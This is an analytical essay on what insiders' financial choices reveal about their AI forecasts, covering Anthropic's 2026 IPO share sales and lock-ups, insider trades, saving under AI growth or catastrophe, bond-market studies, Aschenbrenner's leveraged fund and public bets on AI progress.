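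Alon Brav and Paul Gompers (2003), in *The Role of Lockups in Initial Public Offerings*, compared explanations for lock-ups using US listings from 1988 to 1996. They favoured the view that lock-ups are a commitment not to take advantage of new shareholders, because insiders tended to accept longer ones at companies where they had more scope to do so. James Brau, Val Lambson and Grant McQueen (2005), in *Lockups Revisited*, argued instead that insiders of good companies use lock-ups to signal quality. In their account, a shorter lock-up is enough when the shares are riskier, because each month of waiting is then a greater sacrifice. They found this pattern in about 4,000 listings. Both studies found longer lock-ups at companies that outsiders had trouble judging, so they disagree mainly about the reason. Agreeing to a 180-day lock-up doesn't set a company's insiders apart when nearly every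 company uses the same term.

Laura Field and Gordon Hanka (2001), in *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups*, studied 1,948 lock-ups that ended between 1988 and 1997. When the lock-ups ended, trading volume rose by about 40% and stayed higher, and over three days the shares fell by about 1.5% relative to the market. The drop was larger at companies backed by venture capital firms, which sold more aggressively than executives did. Investors knew the dates in advance, so the fall is hard to explain. But because the dates were fixed months earlier, the sales are poor evidence that the sellers had just become pessimistic.

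### How Anthropic's founders sold

In August 2026, *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*, published by The Information, reported that Anthropic was working on a plan to let existing shareholders sell at the listing and was considering unusually long lock-ups. The prospectus filed on October 26 named all seven founders as sellers but left the number of shares blank, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). An amendment on November 10 gave the number as 3,378,378 shares each.

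The founders apparently agreed to raise $250 million each and worked out that number of shares from there. The same amendment gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, and $250 million divided by the $74 midpoint is 3,378,378. Orders then reached about six times the number of shares on offer, and the banks set the price at $83, which added about $30 million to each founder's proceeds. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) confirms the price from the Form 4 filings of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. After the banks' discount, each founder received about $279 million before tax, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026).

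If seven people sell exactly the same number of shares, they probably decided together, so their sales count as roughly one piece of evidence. People who sell a round dollar amount are usually thinking about how much cash they want, not how far the price might fall.

According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic七名联合创始人拟在IPO中各套现2.5亿美元* (2026), the founders were the only existing shareholders who sold in the offering, and each sold about 1.4% of their shares. Each founder also happens to own about 1.4% of the company. Published figures for each founder's remaining stake range from 237 million to 242 million shares. Subtracting the sale from the September stakes that Lichtenberg lists gives a wider range, from 228 million for Sam McCandlish to 241 million for Tom Brown. The counts probably differ in how they treat stock options and shares already given to charity.

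Founders often keep shares to keep votes, as at Meta and Alphabet. That reason is weaker at Anthropic, because the founders' voting majority doesn't come from their ordinary shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held by a company that the founders own together, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and no right to profits.

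### When everyone else can sell

Anthropic's lock-up ends in steps, whereas most end on a single day. The table combines the schedule in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) with details from Novaknown.

| Date | Who can sell | How much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 19, 2026 | Directors, officers, staff and consultants, past and present, except the founders | Up to 315 million shares |
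| December 15 and January 5 | Mainly larger shareholders | Up to 303 million shares each time |
| January 19 and February 2 | Mainly larger shareholders | Up to 353 million shares each time |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | Employees, who can sell another 35%, and others | 1.7 billion shares |
| About 180 days after the listing | Founders | 29% of their holdings |
| After later earnings reports | Everyone still locked up | The rest, in stages |

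The 315 million shares were 10% of the first group's locked-up shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). Novaknown says that larger shareholders can sell 1.8% of their own shares in December, but if that amounts to 303 million shares, they would have to own more stock than all the lock-ups cover. The figure is probably 1.8% of the whole company.

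Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined equity of roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. How much they sold on the first day is unknown. They don't have to file Form 4, and investors traded 857 million shares that day, so staff could have sold all 315 million or hardly any. Reporters did learn a rough total for the earlier tender offers.

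Officers and directors face stricter rules, and two of them besides the Amodeis have reported trades. Chris Liddell, a director who was formerly Microsoft's finance chief, bought 60,240 shares at the $83 offer price for a total of $4,999,920, so he had evidently decided to invest $5 million.

Purchases with an insider's own money are usually the most informative trades, but Liddell's was easier to make than a purchase on the exchange. Orders were six times the supply, so anyone who could get shares at $83 had good reason to expect a quick gain, and his were worth $6.7 million at the first trade. But he can't easily take that gain, because the law makes directors hand over profits from buying and selling within six months. The purchase is decent evidence that he thought the shares would be worth more than $83 the following May. How much he risked relative to his wealth isn't public.

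By contrast, the finance chief, Krishna Rao, used stock options on November 27 to buy 830,000 shares at $1.30 each and sold them all the same day for about $75 million, according to his filing with the SEC (2026). The box for preset trading plans is unchecked, so he seems to have chosen the day himself. He sold about 5% of his holdings, counting options he hasn't yet earned.

Based on the vesting schedule in the filing, he sold between 8% and 10% of his vested stock and options. The lock-up allowed his group to sell 10%, so he may have sold nearly as much as he could. He had also just got his first chance to sell on an exchange, as CoreWeave's insiders had after their lock-up, so the sale is at most weak evidence that he thought the shares were expensive.

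### Why selling 1.4% says little either way

Selling shares at a listing is evidence of a founder's expectations only if optimists and pessimists would sell at different rates. Suppose that 95 out of 100 founders who expected their shares to fall would sell at least 1% of them at a listing, and that 90 out of 100 who expected a rise would do the same, because almost anyone with $20 billion of stock would want some of it in cash. An observer who thought a founder was equally likely to be an optimist or a pessimist, and then saw her sell that much, should raise the probability that she is a pessimist from 50% to about 51%.

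The small size of the sale is weak evidence of extraordinary confidence, even though by Merton's formula a wildly optimistic founder should have sold much more than 1.4%. Anthropic's founders, like Huang at Nvidia, couldn't sell heavily without alarming other investors, whereas the owner in Leland and Pyle's model was free to sell everything. A pessimistic founder who understood the risk of alarming investors would also sell a little and wait.

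The best evidence that the founders weren't eager to sell comes from the last week before the listing. Between November 10 and the final prospectus, the offering grew from 825 million shares to 980 million, and Anthropic issued essentially all of the extra shares itself. If the founders had supplied them instead, each could have sold another 22 million shares, or about 9% of their holding, to buyers who evidently wanted them. Their restraint is only mildly reassuring, because every share they sold would have replaced one that raised money for the company, and they would have had to explain a sale of roughly $15 billion.

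### Judging the sale by what the price did next

In *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, Tangermann (2026) wrote on November 25 that the founders seemed to have seen "the writing on the wall", although he acknowledged that nobody can determine their motives. The Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报 (2026) also led with the founders' sale and the falling price in *刚上市就套现130亿，7位创始人，集体抛售*, but noted that the prospectus had disclosed the sale in advance.

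By the following week the same sale looked like a mistake. The table shows how much each founder had gained or lost by selling instead of keeping the shares, before tax and the banks' discount. *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개* (Lee, 2026), a Korean analysis of the listing, is the source of the last two prices.

| When | Share price | Result of having sold at $83 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | $96 million worse off |
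| Close, November 20 | $88.30 | $18 million worse off |
| Close, November 24 | $81.91 | $4 million better off |
| Close, November 25 | $82.79 | $1 million better off |
| Close, December 2 | $111.78 | $97 million worse off |

None of these prices can have affected what the founders believed when they agreed to sell. They had fixed the number of shares by November 10, and the banks had set the price before anyone could trade on the exchange. Much of what moved the price afterwards had little to do with Anthropic. Tangermann lists higher inflation than investors expected, new US tariffs, and the resignation and return of Nvidia's chief executive.

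The founders' sale, like Stevens's sales at Nvidia, avoided very little of the drop. Selling at $83 instead of the November 24 price saved Dario Amodei $4 million, but the roughly 237 million shares he kept had lost about $7 billion since the first trade.

Rao's sale is an even better warning against judging sellers by later prices. Few people can have known Anthropic's accounts better than Rao, its finance chief, and he chose which day to sell. He got an average of $90.60 a share, and three trading days later the stock closed at $111.78. Waiting until then would have brought him about $18 million more. He may have known that the price would probably recover and wanted the money anyway, or he may have had no idea that it would.

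### SpaceX, Cerebras and OpenAI

Unlike Anthropic's founders, existing shareholders sold no shares in the year's other large technology offerings, those of SpaceX and Cerebras, as The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reported.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, also owns his AI company, xAI. SpaceX raised about $75 billion in June 2026, and press reports said Musk's lock-up would last 366 days, about twice the usual period. On its face that is a stronger commitment than the Anthropic founders made, because Musk will still own his shares if problems at SpaceX become public within a year.

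But Musk gave up less by not selling than most founders would. He had sold more than $30 billion of Tesla shares in 2021 and 2022, so he didn't need a listing for his first large sum of cash. He cares a lot about control, and his performance awards give him another reason to stay invested. Most of SpaceX's business also isn't AI, so a founder in his position might accept a 366-day lock-up even if he thought xAI was falling behind.

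Anthropic's founders sold shares and SpaceX's didn't, but Anthropic's shares did better in the weeks after listing. SpaceX's shares opened 11% above the offer price of $135 but had fallen to $118.24 by July 23, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. Anthropic's were 35% above their offer price two weeks after listing. This counts against the idea that refusing to sell shows superior knowledge, though two companies over a few weeks can't settle the question.

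Cerebras, which makes AI chips, listed about a month before SpaceX. Its shares had fallen sharply by early November, which hurt employees who had kept theirs, according to The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Anthropic's staff could read about this two weeks before they could first sell their own shares on an exchange. An engineer might therefore have sold her full 10% on the first morning because of what happened at Cerebras, even if her view of AI had not changed.

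OpenAI had not listed by early December 2026, so its leaders haven't yet had to choose between selling and keeping their shares. A listing may reveal less about Sam Altman than about other founders, since he told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in the company.

### If the founders give the money away

All seven Anthropic founders have said that they intend to give 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the commitment is voluntary and not legally binding, and 凤凰网科技 adds that the founders can revoke it. The pledge is therefore fairly weak evidence of what they believe, because a founder who never meant to give could have made it too, and backing out would mainly hurt her reputation. Dario Amodei, however, has already given away more shares than he sold at the listing.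 Lichtenberg reports that 4.6 million shares once counted as his are in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors can recommend grants but can't take the money back.

If the founders do intend to keep their pledges, their holdings reveal less about their beliefs. A founder who plans to keep 20% of $20 billion for herself would still have $400 million if the shares lost 90% of their value, so even that loss would hardly change how she lives. The rest will go to charities, so, like the employees who planned to donate their shares, she has less reason to fear risk. In Leland and Pyle's terms her *R* is small, which makes her stake much weaker evidence than the same stake held by an ordinary owner.

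The effect could be large. By Merton's formula, if her risk aversion is 3, she would need a yearly excess return of 75 percentage points to justify keeping all her wealth in a stock with 50% volatility. If her risk aversion falls to 1, she would need 25 percentage points.

The pledge also makes the sale look a little bigger. If a founder regards only a fifth of her shares, about 48 million, as her own, then the 3.4 million she sold are 7% of her stake rather than 1.4%. That is still a modest share to sell at the first public opportunity.

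There are two good replies to the argument about risk. The first is that $20 billion is too large to count as a marginal donation. Eighty percent of the seven founders' holdings was worth about $110 billion at the offer price, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment, and charities would struggle to use the last $10 billion as effectively as the first. All of that money also depends on one share price, and many of Anthropic's employees plan to give to similar causes. If the shares halved, those causes would lose half their expected funding from all these donors at once, so a careful donor would still have the ordinary reason to diversify.

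The second reply is that a founder's decision to keep or sell her shares would be better evidence of her expectations if she were a donor who truly didn't mind risk. An ordinary founder may sell half her shares to reduce her risk, even if she expects them to do very well. A founder who didn't mind risk would have no such reason to sell. If she expected the shares to do even slightly worse than other investments, she should sell them all and give the charities something better. Keeping them when she was free to sell would therefore show that she expected them to do at least as well, though not how much better. A large sale by her would also be stronger evidence of pessimism than the same sale by someone who was merely prudent.

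That reasoning assumes that she values money equally in every future, which may be wrong for these donors. If she hopes to fund work on the dangers of AI, her money could do the most good if AI advances quickly, which is also when Anthropic's shares are likely to be worth the most. She might then keep the shares even if she expected them to do slightly worse than the market on average.

None of this applies while the lock-up prevents the founders from selling. Around mid-May 2027 they will be able to sell 29% of their holdings. For Dario Amodei, that is about 69 million shares, 20 times as many as he sold in November, and they would be worth $7.7 billion at the December 2 price. Form 4 filings will help to separate his sales from his gifts, but outsiders may have no such record for a founder who is neither an officer nor a director.

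## How AI researchers invest and save their own money

Lock-ups and tender offers limit when insiders can sell their employers' shares. They have much more freedom with the rest of their money, so how they use it could show whether they plan their lives around their forecasts. At least one prominent AI researcher has said he doesn't save for retirement because he expects AI to destroy the world first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, instead borrowed heavily to invest in companies that supply AI data centers. His hedge fund lost about two-thirds of its value in July 2026 but was still well ahead for the year.

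### Why abundance and disaster both argue for spending now

How much a person should save depends on what the money will be worth to her when she spends it. Economists summarise this in a formula called the Ramsey rule:

interest rate = impatience + curvature × expected growth.

The interest rate is measured after inflation. Impatience is how much more she values spending this year than next. Curvature measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to her as she gets richer, and it is the same number as the risk aversion in Merton's formula. Expected growth is how fast she expects her spending to rise each year.

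When the two sides are equal, she is saving the right amount. With impatience of 1%, curvature of 2 and growth of 2%, that happens at an interest rate of 5%. If she starts to expect much faster growth, 5% is no longer enough to justify waiting, and she should save less.

Suppose a 40-year-old researcher can put $10,000 into a fund that she expects to double in value, after inflation, by the time she is 60. Ignoring impatience, the $20,000 will be worth twice what she gave up if she is no richer at 60 than she is now. But if she expects AI to make her ten times richer, and a dollar's value to her falls with the square of her wealth, each dollar will be worth only a hundredth as much to her. The $20,000 would then do her as much good as $200 does today, so she should spend the $10,000 now.

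A colleague of the same age doesn't expect that kind of wealth, but he thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will kill everyone within 20 years. Money would be worth nothing to him after that, which also makes bets on catastrophe awkward. Saving $10,000 gives him a 40% chance of being alive to spend $20,000, worth $8,000 on average, so he should spend the money now too. An outsider who knew only that both had cut their saving couldn't tell which one was optimistic about AI.

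Fear of disaster is a weaker reason to stop saving completely, though. The example assumes that the colleague will have enough to live on at 60 anyway. If he will depend on his savings, they matter a great deal in the futures where he survives. With curvature of 2, his yearly spending at 60, as a fraction of his spending now, should be the square root of (chance of survival × growth of his money):

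| Chance of catastrophe before he is 60 | Spending he should plan for at 60, compared with now |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 141% |
| 60% | 89% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 99% | 14% |

Even at 90%, he should still be putting a fair amount aside.

### What bond markets show about investors at large

If enough people expected AI to cause explosive growth or human extinction, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore proposed using long-term real interest rates to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, defining it as AI that pushes world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. With the same impatience and curvature as before, certainty of 30% growth would imply a real rate of about 61%. A 10% chance of 30% growth, with 2% growth otherwise, would imply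 about 9%, compared with 5% if 2% growth were certain.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and a greater risk of extinction lowers prices.

Chow and colleagues tested whether growth and interest rates move together, using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, along with inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The bond evidence is thin because these bonds have existed for only a few decades and the 10- to 20-year periods overlap.

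In the blog post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

One reply, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth from AI might bring new goods as well as more of what people already buy. Someone who expects a drug that slows ageing to go on sale in 2040 has a reason to save for it, even if she also expects to be richer by then.

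Maresca (2025) raises a different problem, which matters more for interpreting what a researcher does with her savings. In its model, wealth has strategic value once AI arrives, so households accept lower returns to build it up. The researcher in the example above stops saving because she expects to share in the abundance. If she instead expected AI to take her job and halve her spending, the $20,000 at 60 would do her as much good as $80,000 today, so she should save all she can. Maresca still predicts upward pressure on interest rates, so Chow and colleagues could be right about bonds even if many believers in fast AI progress are saving more.

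In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied yields on US government bonds, the returns buyers get at the current price, around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors reasoned as Chow and colleagues expect, good news about AI should have raised long-term yields. Yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

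Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast when general AI will arrive. Yields fell mainly around releases after which the forecast date moved earlier. Dropping any one, two or three releases didn't remove the pattern. Yields didn't rise after the disappointing releases, however, perhaps because even those were good news by other measures.

In the simplest model, with curvature of 2, the average release lowered the growth investors expected by 0.049 percentage points a year. It could also have lowered the yearly chance they gave to either extinction or a world without scarcity by 0.098 points. Neither is an obvious reaction to better AI, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss alternatives in which investors expect faster growth, for instance because the gains go to wealthy people who save a lot and buy safe bonds, or because AI improves the government's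 finances and makes its debt safer. They say their data can't show which explanation is right.

The effect may also depend on whether the model is open, meaning that anyone can download it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones.

All of this evidence measures investors in general, including pension funds, banks and foreign governments, few of whom have first-hand knowledge of AI labs. Insiders are too few to move these prices much by themselves. Anthropic's employees hold about $232 billion in equity by the estimate cited earlier, which is less than 1% of US government debt, so bond prices would hardly change if they all stopped saving.

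### Researchers who say they don't save

In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an Atlantic article, Wong (2025) interviewed two researchers who connected AI with their retirement. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said he doesn't put money into a 401(k), the main US workplace retirement account, because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said he expects everything to be fully automated by the time he could use retirement savings, if people are still here. His answer covers both cases in the examples above, abundance and extinction.

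Both men run nonprofits that warn about AI, and neither has his main job at a company that builds frontier models. They therefore tell us less about what insiders at the labs believe than an engineer at OpenAI or Google would.

Retirement accounts are private, so outsiders have only the two men's word. Soares described something he does, while Hendrycks described the world he expects and didn't say that he has no savings. Someone who skips a 401(k) may also still save in other ways. The account gives a tax break in exchange for locking money up, usually until the saver is almost 60, so someone who expects great changes within ten years might prefer an ordinary brokerage account, which allows withdrawals at any time.

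Even a person who expects disaster should sometimes contribute to a retirement account. Suppose her employer matches her contributions dollar for dollar, so that putting in $1,000 gives her $2,000. If she then leaves the job and withdraws the money early, she owes a 10% penalty and has $1,800 before income tax, compared with the $1,000 of taxable salary she gave up. Turning down the match would be a mistake unless she expected disaster very soon, so a refusal might be better evidence of how she likes to live than of her forecast.

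A private decision about saving is normally a cue, but it becomes partly a signal when someone tells a reporter about it. Soares stood to gain from being believed, since he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the month after the article appeared. He is probably sincere, because he has argued for years that disaster is nearly certain, and saving nothing makes sense for someone who believes that. But the statement reveals little about his views that isn't clear from the book's title.

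Interviews are also a poor guide to how common this is. A reporter who asks about AI and retirement will quote the researcher who has stopped saving and leave out the colleague who contributes the maximum every year. Nobody appears to have published a survey of how AI company staff save or invest. A useful survey would need to compare them with people of the same age and income in other industries and collect their reasons, since a young engineer with $5 million of company stock may ignore her 401(k) simply because she feels rich.

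### A former researcher bets on his forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence within a few years and has responded by trying to own as much capital as possible. In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, he published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*. The next month he launched a hedge fund of the same name, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026). *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker profile that describes the "Leopold trade", investors' name for buying shares in companies that supply data centers and betting against software companies that AI might displace.

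The fund did extremely well for two years. It gained 439% in the first half of 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarized in 每日经济新闻's *神话落幕！华尔街“AI股神”婚礼前爆仓出局* (2026), and CNBC put its assets at $45 billion in early July.

Much of that depended on borrowed money. At its highest, the fund's leverage was close to four, meaning it held about $4 of investments for every $1 of its investors' money. For example, a fund with $100 from investors and $300 of loans could own $400 of shares. If the shares fell by 17%, they would be worth $332, leaving investors only $32 after subtracting the loans. Leverage would then be above ten, and the fund's banks would demand more cash, which usually forces a fund to sell.

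In July, AI hardware shares fell sharply while software shares, which the fund had bet against, recovered. Investors were worried about the size of AI companies' capital spending and about higher borrowing costs, according to Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026) in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*. At the end of the month, the fund sold its loan-financed shares to the investment firm Citadel. The Financial Times put the sale at about $16 billion and said the fund had kept roughly $5 billion of Anthropic shares, according to 李 in *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*. On the day the news came out, CoreWeave rose about 22%, and the memory-chip maker Sandisk and the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy each rose about 26%.

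A sale forced by lenders is no evidence of what the seller expects. Aschenbrenner's July 24 letter to investors is only slightly better evidence of his confidence. According to 每日经济新闻, he called the turmoil a strategic moment to invest and invited them to add money on August 1. He may well have meant it, but the fund needed cash to satisfy its lenders, so he had an unusually strong incentive to persuade investors that week.

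His November letter is more informative about what he expects, because the fund wasn't accepting new money. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told investors most of today's companies would lose their value on the way to superintelligence. He favoured Anthropic and robots, and expected Nvidia, gold and property to do badly. The letter reported losses of 67% in July and 65% for the third quarter after fees, yet the fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September. An investment of $100 in January had grown to $539 by the end of June. By the end of September it was worth about $189, and $100 invested at the end of June was worth $35.

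Aschenbrenner's fund has stopped borrowing and suspended bets on falling prices. He wrote that it would accept volatility but never again risk its existence, "even if we are totally wrong". His smaller bets reflect a change of mind about risk, since his AI forecast is as bold as before.

The original bets suggest enormous confidence, if he chose them as he would have for his own savings. By Merton's formula, a person who puts four times her wealth into shares with 50% volatility must expect them to beat the safe rate by 300 percentage points a year if her risk aversion is 3, and by 100 points if it is 1. Borrowing is also evidence of when an investor expects the boom, which most investments are not. A heavily indebted investor has to be right before the next large fall in prices, while one who owns shares outright can wait fifteen years.

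### What a quarterly filing leaves out

Most of what followers knew about Situational Awareness came from its Form 13F filings, which list the securities an investment manager held on the last day of the quarter. US law requires managers with at least $100 million of certain listed securities to file the form within 45 days of the end of each quarter (SKRC, 2026, a law firm's compliance newsletter).

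The fund's reported total grew from $1.0 billion in March 2025 to $20.2 billion in June 2026, according to HoldingsIntel's *Situational Awareness LP*. Two memory-chip makers, Sandisk and Micron, made up 55.5% of the June total, or about $11 billion. *Situational Awareness' 13F Reveals an $11 Billion AI Bet That Unraveled* (Richmond, 2026) describes how the bet had already collapsed by the time the filing became public in mid-August. Anyone who copied the portfolio that day would have bought positions the fund no longer held. Form 4 filings are far more current.

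The latest filing by Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund shows about $1.6 billion in holdings as of September 30, down 92% in one quarter, according to Beren (2026), *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that Aschenbrenner lost faith in AI. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* describes the same filing as a recovery, because the fund had been buying AI shares and options again after its July sale. The filing also excluded the fund's Anthropic stake, because Anthropic had not yet listed. In July, that stake was worth about three times as much as everything in the September filing.

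| What an outsider might want to know | Does a 13F show it? | At Situational Awareness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US-listed shares at the end of the quarter | Yes | $20.2 billion in June 2026 |
| Options | Yes, at the value of the shares they cover | $9.8 billion of the $13.7 billion total in March 2026 |
| Short positions | No | Large bets against software shares |
| Loans | No | Leverage close to four at its highest |
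| Shares in private companies | No | About $5 billion of Anthropic in July |
| Trades since the end of the quarter | No | The sale to Citadel |
| Whose money it is | No | The manager's own stake is not listed |

Options cause the most confusion because funds report puts at the full value of the shares they cover, according to Arkolith, a site that tracks these filings. A put is an option that gains value when a share falls, so a fund that spends $5 million on puts covering $100 million of Nvidia shares adds $100 million to its reported total, although it is betting against Nvidia. In Blarkad's *Situational Awareness LP*, derivatives make up most of that fund's total in March, while HoldingsIntel shows only shares in June. The total rose by only 48% between those dates, just before the crash, but the value of the shares alone rose about fivefold, from $3.9 billion to $20.2 billion.

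A bet against a company can also be a bet on AI. In March the fund held a small put position on Infosys, an Indian company that sells programming and other technology services. The position would gain value if AI took over that work. A bet against Nvidia is also compatible with expecting AI to keep advancing. In his November letter, Aschenbrenner says he expects both superintelligence and a weaker Nvidia.

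Whose money is at risk matters as much as what it buys. Hedge fund managers commonly keep about 20% of the profits. Suppose a manager has $50 million of his own in a $10 billion fund. If the fund gained 50%, his firm would earn $1 billion in fees. If it lost 50%, he would lose $25 million of his savings, along with future fees and some of his reputation. He could reasonably take risks for the fund that he would never take with his own money. The filings don't show how much of Aschenbrenner's wealth is in the fund.

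His household was also exposed to AI through the job of his wife, Avital Balwit. Varun notes that she is chief of staff to the chief executive of Anthropic, which was the fund's largest private investment.

### Why an AI engineer might own Treasury bills

Unlike a fund manager looking for ways to bet on AI, most lab employees already have too much of their wealth tied to it. An engineer might have $4 million of her employer's shares, future pay worth $3 million today and $1 million in savings. If her pay and shares both depend on AI doing well, $7 million of her $8 million is tied to AI. The executive in an earlier example wanted only 40% of her wealth in her company's shares, even though she expected them to beat the safe rate by 30 percentage points a year. By that standard, the engineer would want $3.2 million tied to AI, less than half the current amount.

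She can't sell her future salary and may have to wait for a tender offer to sell her shares, so she can freely move only her savings. Treasury bills would be a sensible choice even if she were as optimistic as Aschenbrenner. A US index fund would spread her risk less than it appears to, because Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet make up a large part of it. Putting her $1 million into chip companies would reveal much more about her forecast, because it would add to a risk she already has too much of.

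If AI becomes good enough to do an AI researcher's job, she could lose her salary just as AI shares soar, and owning some would then protect her. A translator or a junior programmer elsewhere has the same reason to own AI shares but usually starts with none. Such a person might buy them as insurance against AI progress, even if she thought that progress fairly unlikely.

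## Public bets and prediction-market trades

A public bet concerns one claim at known odds, so it is easier to interpret than a portfolio that outsiders can only partly see. But few of the people who have bet publicly on AI were insiders, and most bettors staked sums they could easily afford to lose. Some insiders appear to have bet secretly on prediction markets about launch dates and other company news. Those trades show what they knew about the next announcement, but very little about how far they expect AI to progress.

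### What the odds imply

Suppose someone stakes *S* dollars to win *T* and gives herself a probability *p* of winning. Her expected gain is *p* × *T* and her expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *S*, so the bet pays on average only if

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *T*).

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll. MacAskill wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. Normal growth is about 2%. At these odds, MacAskill would expect to profit only if he thinks the chance of such a boom is above 20%, and Moll only if he thinks it is below 20%. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen took MacAskill's side at the same odds, each staking $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho, according to the agreed terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

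The 20% is only a lower bound on MacAskill's estimate, which could be 25% or 90%. To tell which, an outsider would need to know the worst odds he would have accepted.

If a dollar would be worth half as much to MacAskill in a boom, he would need to put the probability of a boom above 33% to accept the bet. He also has to trust Moll to pay, because nobody is holding the money. A one in five chance that Moll wouldn't pay would, by itself, raise the minimum probability from 20% to 24%. However, Moll would pay MacAskill's winnings to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. Like the donors at Anthropic, MacAskill might value that money most in a boom and accept the bet with a probability below 20%. Delay matters little because nobody has paid anything yet and the sums rise with inflation.

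Albanie has worked as a researcher at Google DeepMind, so his side of the bet is the best evidence of insider opinion. He could have taken that side even if he thought explosive growth by 2033 was quite unlikely.

### A bet by a former OpenAI employee

Miles Brundage committed himself to a much higher probability. He left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there, and that December he made a bet with Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of generative AI. They listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks.

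To expect a profit, Brundage therefore needs a chance of winning above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Marcus needs only about a 9% chance, so he could have accepted the bet even if he thought he would probably lose. He added a note asking readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

Some of the ten tasks are fairly ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film or writing legal briefs without inventing cases. Three others are to produce a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber discovery, each with little or no human involvement. AI can fail only two of the ten, so it has to complete at least one of those three. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, but AI has advanced so much since then that the figure is badly out of date.

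The charity arrangement makes the 91% less convincing as a measure of Brundage's confidence. Both men pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only which charities get the money. Suppose Brundage thinks a dollar does half as much good at Marcus's charity as at his own. Losing would then cost him the equivalent of $10,000, and winning would gain him $1,000. He would still need a 91% probability to come out ahead, but betting with a somewhat lower forecast would cost him little. At 80%, he would expect to lose the equivalent of $1,200, which a newly independent researcher might gladly accept in return for the attention.

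His work depends on his judgment about AI, so the risk of embarrassment from losing in public could also have made him more careful. The bet is good evidence that a recent insider thought very rapid progress likely, and weaker evidence that he put the chance as high as 91%.

### How the wording can decide a bet

Matthew Barnett has bet on both sides of the argument about AI. In 2022, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, he and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that at most one milestone on a list would be reached before January 2026. One milestone was a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They conceded before the deadline and paid.

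In January 2023, Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, took the optimistic side of a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Barnett bet $500 at even odds that by January 30, 2029 an AI would get A's on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. ChatGPT had just got a D on one of Caplan's exams, and Caplan had won 24 bets in a row, according to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. The two bets are consistent, because someone can doubt that several milestones will arrive in four years and still expect good exam results in six, but either bet alone could easily give the wrong impression of Barnett's views.

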